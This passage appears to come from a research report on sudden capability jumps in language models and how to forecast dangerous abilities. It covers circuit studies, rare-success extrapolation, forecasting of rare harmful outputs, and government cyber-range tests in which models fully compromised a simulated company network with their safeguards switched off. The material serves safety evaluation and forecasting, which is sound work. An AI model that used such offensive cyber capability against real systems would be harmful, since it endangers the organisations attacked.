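Induction heads and addition circuits are unusually easy to identify. A typical benchmark question draws on many pieces of knowledge, and researchers rarely know which components provide them. Even in 2025 and 2026, little work connects an abrupt internal change to particular benchmark items, and most of it concerns simple test sentences and models with about a billion parameters or fewer.

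The closest work is by Baherwani and colleagues, who followed single questions through repeated Pythia runs. They link the jumps in performance to attention heads abruptly learning which tokens to attend to. They also brought out an ability before the model would have shown it naturally, by intervening on a small set of heads in a pretrained model. This is stronger evidence for the link than a match in timing, but the skills were elementary.

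Dahiya and Blondin (2026), in *Copying Before Suppression*, studied a kind of question on which Pythia models temporarily get worse during training. In a sentence like "Anna and Ben went to the shop, and Ben gave the bag to", the right continuation is "Anna". Early in training, the models prefer the repeated name, and their accuracy falls below 50% even as their average loss improves. The researchers attribute this to a temporary imbalance between two computations, one of which develops later. In three models with 160 million to 1 billion parameters, copying the weights of a fully trained attention head into an early checkpoint produced 35% to 68% of the improvement in preference for the right name seen by the end of training. A benchmark score could therefore dip and recover because one part of a mechanism develops before another.

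*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) uses tasks closer to ordinary benchmarks, but its results are harder to interpret. It follows the 1-billion-parameter OLMo-2 into the final phase of training, when the developers switched to a different mix of data. Accuracy rose from 27% to 60% on the science questions of ARC Easy, from 2% to 37% on addition, and from 38% to 98% on a multiple-choice test about colours. The paper suggests that the new data resembled the tests, so these jumps probably reflect a change in what the model was taught rather than a threshold of scale.

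The circuits also don't give a simple explanation of the jumps. On the colour test, removing the identified circuit cut accuracy to between 28% and 30%. Removing the same number of randomly chosen components cut it to between 38% and 63%, so the number of components removed accounted for much of the damage. With a smaller version of the circuit, random removal did just as much harm. On a test of choosing between two names, the circuit was important throughout the main phase of training but mattered much less after the switch. A circuit found in one checkpoint may therefore not be the one the model relies on after a jump.

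## What each answer implies for forecasting dangerous capabilities

Governments and AI companies would like to know, before anyone trains a model, whether it will be able to break into a company's network. They can test only existing models, and what they can learn from those tests about the next model depends on what causes the sharp jumps in performance on single benchmark questions.

### Measuring rare successes

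If success probabilities rise smoothly, there will be some warning of dangerous abilities, because smaller models will occasionally succeed. Suppose a small model succeeds at a task once in 10,000 attempts, and a model ten times larger succeeds once in 100. We can extrapolate from these rates using the smooth law from the mirage argument, exp(−*cN*⁻ᵃ). Minus the logarithm of the success probability is 9.2 for the small model and 4.6 for the larger one, so a tenfold increase in size halves this value, and *a* is about 0.30. Two more tenfold increases would reduce the value to 2.3 and then 1.15, which correspond to success probabilities of 10% and 32%.

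The same two measurements are also compatible with very different futures:

| Relative model size | 1 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smooth law | 0.01% | 1% | 10% | 32% |
| Accelerated growth | 0.01% | 1% | 32% | 87% |
| Single jump between sizes 10 and 100 | 0.01% | 1% | 95% | 95% |
| Single jump between sizes 100 and 1,000 | 0.01% | 1% | 1% | 95% |

With accelerated growth, the first tenfold step divides the total loss on the answer by 2, the next by 4 and the next by 8. Hu and colleagues saw improvement speed up like this, but only in averages over small sets of questions. In the last two rows, the early successes come from a crude method such as guessing, and the model later suddenly learns a reliable method. If the jump comes late, the smooth forecast is first too high and then far too low.

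Testing a third model would help check the law, but the model must be large enough to have a measurable success rate. The law predicts that a model ten times smaller than the first would succeed once in 100 million attempts, which is too rare to measure. For a model about three times larger than the first, it predicts a success rate of 0.15%. A clearly different result would be a reason to distrust the forecast, but a matching result would not rule out a jump at a larger size.

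Rare successes also take many attempts to find. If each attempt has a small probability *p* of success, the chance of *n* failures in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ ≈ *e*^(−*pn*). This falls to 5% when *n* is about 3/*p*, so a tester needs about that many attempts for a 95% chance of seeing at least one success. That means 300 attempts with the larger model and 30,000 with the smaller. Repeating a short question 30,000 times is cheap, but 30,000 simulated attacks at $100 each would cost $3 million.

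One success does not measure the rate precisely, but even a large error in the smaller model's rate changes the forecast only modestly. If its true rate were ten times lower, the forecast for size 100 would rise from 10% to 16%. The forecast is more sensitive to the larger model's rate. If that rate were 2% instead of 1%, the forecast would rise to 19%. However, the larger model's rate takes far fewer attempts to measure.

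However, the scoring has to be extremely reliable. If an automatic checker wrongly passes one failed attempt in 1,000, the small model will have about ten false successes for every real one.

Even genuine early progress may not predict when a capability will jump. In Howe's experiments with induction heads, models' ability to copy repeated sequences improved slightly before it jumped, but the timing of the early improvement was almost unrelated to the timing of the jump (rank correlation −0.03). These experiments looked within single training runs of very small models, so they do not directly test forecasts across model sizes, but they are a reason not to rely on early behaviour alone.

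### Predicting how many tasks, but not which

If each task has its own sharp threshold, as the quantization model suggests, a model below a task's threshold may show no sign that larger models will solve it. The total number of tasks solved can still follow a reliable trend. Suppose a model family has solved 40 of 100 tasks and solves ten more with each doubling of compute. A forecaster can expect the next model to solve 50, but without knowing the order in which tasks are learned, can give each unsolved task only a one in six chance of being among the next ten. If exactly one of the 60 unsolved tasks is dangerous, the chance that the family has learned it reaches one half after three doublings.

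The risk can also rise suddenly with no sign of it in the benchmark score, which rises steadily. Suppose the danger comes from combining five particular tasks, all still unsolved, and the score rises by ten points with each doubling. If the models learn to do the remaining tasks in random order, the chance that they can do all five is 0.3% after two doublings, 12% after four, 39% after five and 100% after six.

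A forecaster can do better than this by learning something about the order in which networks learn skills. They tend to learn frequent skills first, so a skill that rarely appears in the training data should arrive late unless the developer adds more examples of it. The forecast therefore depends as much on the training data as on the amount of compute, and outsiders seldom know what the data contains.

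### Predicting a distribution of outcomes

If the timing of jumps is partly random, the table's 10% at size 100 could mean two things. Every model of that size might succeed in one attempt out of ten, or one model in ten might succeed nearly every time and the rest almost never. Researchers could test which pattern is more likely by training many copies of small models with different random seeds. The estimate of 3/*p* then applies to training runs instead of attempts. If one run in ten learns the skill, researchers need about 30 runs for a 95% chance of seeing one that does.

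Nobody would train 30 copies of a frontier model for this purpose. The best available forecast would be a probability extrapolated from smaller runs, and a single large run could neither confirm nor refute it. For example, a 10% forecast may have been right even if the model turns out to have the skill.

This randomness matters much less once the model exists, because a developer can then test that model. But the results may not carry over to another model trained with the same recipe.

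### Watching for a precursor

If a circuit causes the jump, a forecaster can monitor it during the training run and doesn't have to guess how one run will differ from another. It is hard to know which circuit to measure, and to avoid false alarms like those that previous-token heads gave in some of Howe's experiments.

A forecaster may also fail when the training recipe changes. In grokking experiments, Howe built a forecaster from several internal measurements. It gave a median warning of 10,400 steps, about 60% of the delay before the network generalised. It gave no warning on runs where the training was altered to change when the network generalised, because the alterations disturbed the measurements that kept false alarms down. A simpler measurement still gave between 4,400 and 16,400 steps of warning, but was more prone to false alarms. Frontier developers often change their training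 methods, so a precursor that works only under a fixed recipe would be of limited use to them.

### Making the jump come earlier

Forecasters can sometimes learn about a future ability before it appears. Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, found that fine-tuning (training an existing model further on examples of a task) made abilities emerge in weaker models than prompting alone did. With more fine-tuning examples, the abilities emerged in even weaker models.

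They used checkpoints from openly available models with 3, 7 and 13 billion parameters, and took average pretraining loss as the scaling axis. They described performance as flat until the loss *L* fell to a value *E*, and rising in a straight line after that:

$$\text{performance}=A\max(E-L,\,0)+B,$$

where *B* is the score from guessing and *A* sets the slope. Fine-tuning moved the corner to a higher loss. For *D* fine-tuning examples, they modelled its position as

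$$E(D)=k(\log D)^{\alpha}+C.$$

They fitted *k*, α and *C* to models that scored no better than chance when only prompted. They then extrapolated *D* down to the few examples in an ordinary prompt to forecast the loss at which a prompted model would begin to improve.

The predicted loss at emergence was within 0.1 nats of the true value on all four benchmarks, and often much closer. In some cases, the method predicted emergence from models trained with a quarter of the compute that emergence required. But an error of 0.1 nats is substantial over such a short range. If the loss is near 2 nats and falls as compute to the power −0.05, reducing it by 0.1 takes almost three times as much compute.

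A fourfold lead is also modest, since successive models can differ by more than that. In the worked example, quadrupling the model's size raises the success probability only from 1% to about 5%, so rare successes would already have given the same warning. Fine-tuning is most useful where ordinary prompting produces no successes.

The results do not support one account of jumps over the others. Snell and colleagues found that MMLU and CommonsenseQA still showed emergence when they measured the probability of the right answer, which counts against the idea that scoring alone explains the jumps. But they studied benchmark averages, so the bend in their curve could reflect many questions with different thresholds. Their formula also assumes a bend, so it cannot show how sharp the change is.

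The method is also risky to use on dangerous tasks. Even the researchers' smallest fine-tuning sets often needed a few hundred examples. A developer who fine-tuned a model on that many examples of successful attacks would make it more dangerous in order to forecast a later one. But an attacker who obtained the model's weights could do the same, so the fine-tuned model's performance is worth knowing apart from the forecast.

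### Forecasting from thousands of queries to billions

A behaviour can also be too rare to appear in testing but common enough to appear once millions of people use the same model. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) tried to predict this in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*. They extrapolated over the number of queries to an existing model, rather than forecasting what a larger model would do.

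If query *i* produces the behaviour with probability *p*ᵢ, the chance of seeing it at least once over *n* queries is

$$1-\prod_{i=1}^{n}(1-p_i).$$

Often, much of the risk comes from the few queries with the highest probabilities. Jones and colleagues gave each query the score −log(−log *p*ᵢ) and found that the highest scores tended to rise linearly with the logarithm of the number of queries. The highest probability among *n* queries is then approximately exp(−*cn*^−β), for some positive β. This has the same form as the smooth law, with the number of queries in place of model size. If the riskiest of 100 queries works once in 10,000 attempts, and the riskiest of 1,000 works once in 100, the forecast success rate is 10% for the riskiest of 10,000 and 32% for the riskiest of 100,000.

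The researchers tested this on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information, using two Claude models and their base versions. They used 100 to 1,000 queries to predict the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and too low 34% of the time. A simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores was too low 72% of the time. The first method's average error was still 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, so some of its forecasts must have missed by much more than that.

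Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, found a case where the method was much less reliable. They used real user prompts marked as toxic and measured the probability that a model would begin its response with an offensive word. The method underestimated the highest probability for all eleven language models they tested, which had between 270 million and 32 billion parameters. In one example, chosen because the error was large, a forecast from 250 prompts to 2,050 was too low by a factor of about 60.

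They trace such errors partly to kinds of input missing from the test set. If one prompt in 100 million makes a model likely to comply with a harmful request, a test of a million prompts will probably contain none, while ten billion real prompts will contain about a hundred. A line fitted to the ordinary prompts does not reflect the unusual ones. The tail of the scores can also curve upwards without a separate kind of input. Random error in the highest test scores usually pushes the forecast towards overestimating the risk, but in these eleven models it was not enough to offset the underestimate.

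Extrapolating across model sizes can cause a similar problem. A new circuit may account for almost none of a small model's successes but nearly all of a larger model's. In both cases, a line fitted to the existing data tracks the wrong source of risk and underestimates the risk.

Schwarzer and Niekum changed the model instead of the forecaster, fine-tuning models so that the worst results on a large set of inputs would follow the line fitted to a small one. In a game where a language model had to keep a password secret, this reduced the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60. The improvement on toxic prompts was smaller, with a median factor of 3.3 for the 600-million-parameter model. This may help a developer predict how an existing model will behave in wide use, but it does not help predict the abilities of a model that nobody has trained yet.

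### A test that fell on its first use

The AI Security Institute, a UK government body that tests frontier models, spent five months building Zero Energy, a simulated company network with stronger security controls than the institute's earlier simulations and no deliberately planted way in. The institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that OpenAI's two Astra models compromised the network in every completed run, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, gives the counts as 11 out of 11 for GPT-6 Astra and 12 out of 12 for GPT-6.2 Astra. The institute's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that "we expected this range to hold for a lot longer".

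The true success rate may have risen by less than the full range from 0% to 100%. Eleven successes in eleven attempts are compatible with a rate as low as 76%, and if GPT-5.6 Sol had 12 attempts, 12 failures are compatible with a rate as high as 22%. Even a rise from 22% to 76% is large, and under the smooth law with *a* = 0.5 it would require about 30 times the scale. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) also reports that the institute cautioned that GPT-5.6 Sol might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompting.

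The count of complete solves does not show whether GPT-5.6 Sol got nowhere or nearly finished. Other tests of the same two models show a more gradual change. The figures below, apart from the first row, come from Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*:

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Zero Energy, completed runs | No solves | 11 of 11 |
| CyScenarioBench, average success | 27% | 59% |
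| FrontierCyber, easy challenges | 14% | 63% |
| FrontierCyber, medium challenges | 15% | 30% |
| FrontierCyber, hard challenges | 17% | 39% |
| FrontierCyber, elite challenges | 0% | 0% |

Most of these scores roughly doubled, while success on the easy challenges more than quadrupled. GPT-5.6 Sol did slightly better on hard challenges than on easy ones, so the labels are a poor guide to which challenges are difficult for this model. Someone who saw only the FrontierCyber scores would expect a clear improvement on Zero Energy, but probably not a perfect record.

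An earlier and easier network, The Last Ones, provides better evidence of partial progress because it requires 32 steps. In April 2026, the AI Security Institute reported that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 completed 16 steps on average. Claude Mythos Preview averaged 22 and was the first model to finish, which it did in three of its ten runs. A later checkpoint finished six times out of ten, according to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*. In a later comparison described by The Decoder, GPT-5.6 Sol nearly completed the whole simulation.

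The step counts gave some warning, since models got halfway before any finished. But the average makes progress look smoother than it was. If Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps over ten attempts and completed all 32 in three of them, the other seven averaged only about 18, little more than Opus 4.6's average. This suggests that one or more difficult steps near the middle stopped most attempts, and that a model that got past them could often finish. A forecaster who assumed that all 32 steps were equally hard would have missed this.

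Graded measurements such as time and cost remain useful after a model always succeeds. Constantin reports that GPT-6 Astra's median solve of Zero Energy took 42.6 hours and cost $429, while GPT-6.2 Astra's took 15.4 hours and cost $168. Both models had a pass rate of 100%, so pass rates alone don't show this improvement.

The AI Security Institute did have a trend to extrapolate, because it estimates the length of cybersecurity tasks that models can complete, measured by how long human experts need. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every 8 months. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that the institute shortened the estimate to 4.7 months in February 2026, and that newer models then exceeded that projection too. Over a year, the first rate gives a 2.8-fold increase and the second a 5.9-fold increase. The forecasters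 correctly expected growth but repeatedly underestimated its speed. That looks more like accelerated growth than a jump from a flat line, although the institute itself has described the gains of Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 as "jumps".

These results don't isolate the effect of scale, because successive releases can also differ in training data, training methods and tool use, and these changes can improve a particular skill more than additional compute would. Zero Energy also had no active defenders, and a setup error gave the models more initial access than the institute intended. The institute had switched off the models' cyber safeguards. The results therefore measure what the models could do under those conditions, not how often an ordinary user could do the same.

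### Why a mirage can be a real jump in risk

According to the mirage argument, a jump that disappears under a gentler scoring rule is an artefact of measurement. That is a good reason to use the gentler rule for forecasting, but not for judging harm. An attacker who completes 31 of 32 steps and then fails may do much less damage than one who completes them all. Snell and colleagues similarly note that the measure that matters to policymakers may really be discontinuous.

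The success rate at which a model becomes dangerous depends on how many attempts an attacker can make. If failures do the attacker little harm and go unnoticed, a success rate of one in 10,000 gives a 63% chance of at least one success in 10,000 attempts, so the model becomes dangerous well before it looks competent on a single try. If the first failure alerts the defenders, only the success rate on one attempt matters, and the model becomes dangerous later.

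Cost can create another threshold. If every attempt costs $168, a model that succeeds once in 10,000 tries costs about $1.7 million per success, one that succeeds 1% of the time costs $16,800, and one that succeeds 32% of the time costs $525. Attackers with a fixed budget might ignore the first two models and adopt the third. Misuse could therefore rise abruptly even if the underlying ability improved as the smooth law predicts.

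### Testing intervals and safety margins

Company safety frameworks turn continuous measurements, such as success rates, into categories. Under OpenAI's framework, a model can reach the Critical threshold in cybersecurity by devising and carrying out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a broad goal. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) placed that model family in the lower High category in July. Thesis9 reports that OpenAI had rated both GPT-6.2 models Critical by 17 November. A forecaster who looked only at the categories would have seen one sudden change in four months.

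Before releasing Astra, OpenAI announced that it could no longer rule out the Critical level and had expanded its tests of safeguards and security. Acting once a dangerous capability can't be ruled out provides a safety margin, even if no one knows whether the capability will emerge gradually or suddenly. But this approach relies on testing a model that is already well into development, so it gives less warning than a successful forecast from smaller models.

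Testing at fixed intervals requires an assumption about how much can change between tests. Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in 2023, called for tests after every fourfold increase in effective compute, which counts improvements in training methods as well as raw compute. Suppose a developer using that interval wants to act before a model's success rate on some task exceeds 10%. If the model follows the smooth law in the worked example, with effective compute in place of size, the developer should act when a test shows 3%, because the rate could reach 10% before the next test. If progress accelerates as in the table, the developer should act at 0.5%. Finding a single success takes about 600 attempts at 0.5%, compared with 100 at 3%.

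A trigger of this kind doesn't work for a jump that comes without early successes. Frequent tests during training would limit how long such a jump went unnoticed, but they would not predict it. If the timing varies randomly between runs, testing the actual run would work better than assuming it will resemble an earlier one.

The European Union's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for developers of the most advanced models to estimate when their models will reach a higher risk tier, using a range of dates or a probability distribution if they choose. It also calls for safety margins that reflect uncertainty in the assessment. This approach does not depend on smooth progress on each task, and a probability distribution can include the chance of an early jump. Choosing the width of the distribution is harder, but the institute's experience with cyber forecasts suggests that developers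 should allow for growth well above the recent trend. They should also set safety margins in time as well as compute, because a better training method can arrive without any increase in scale.
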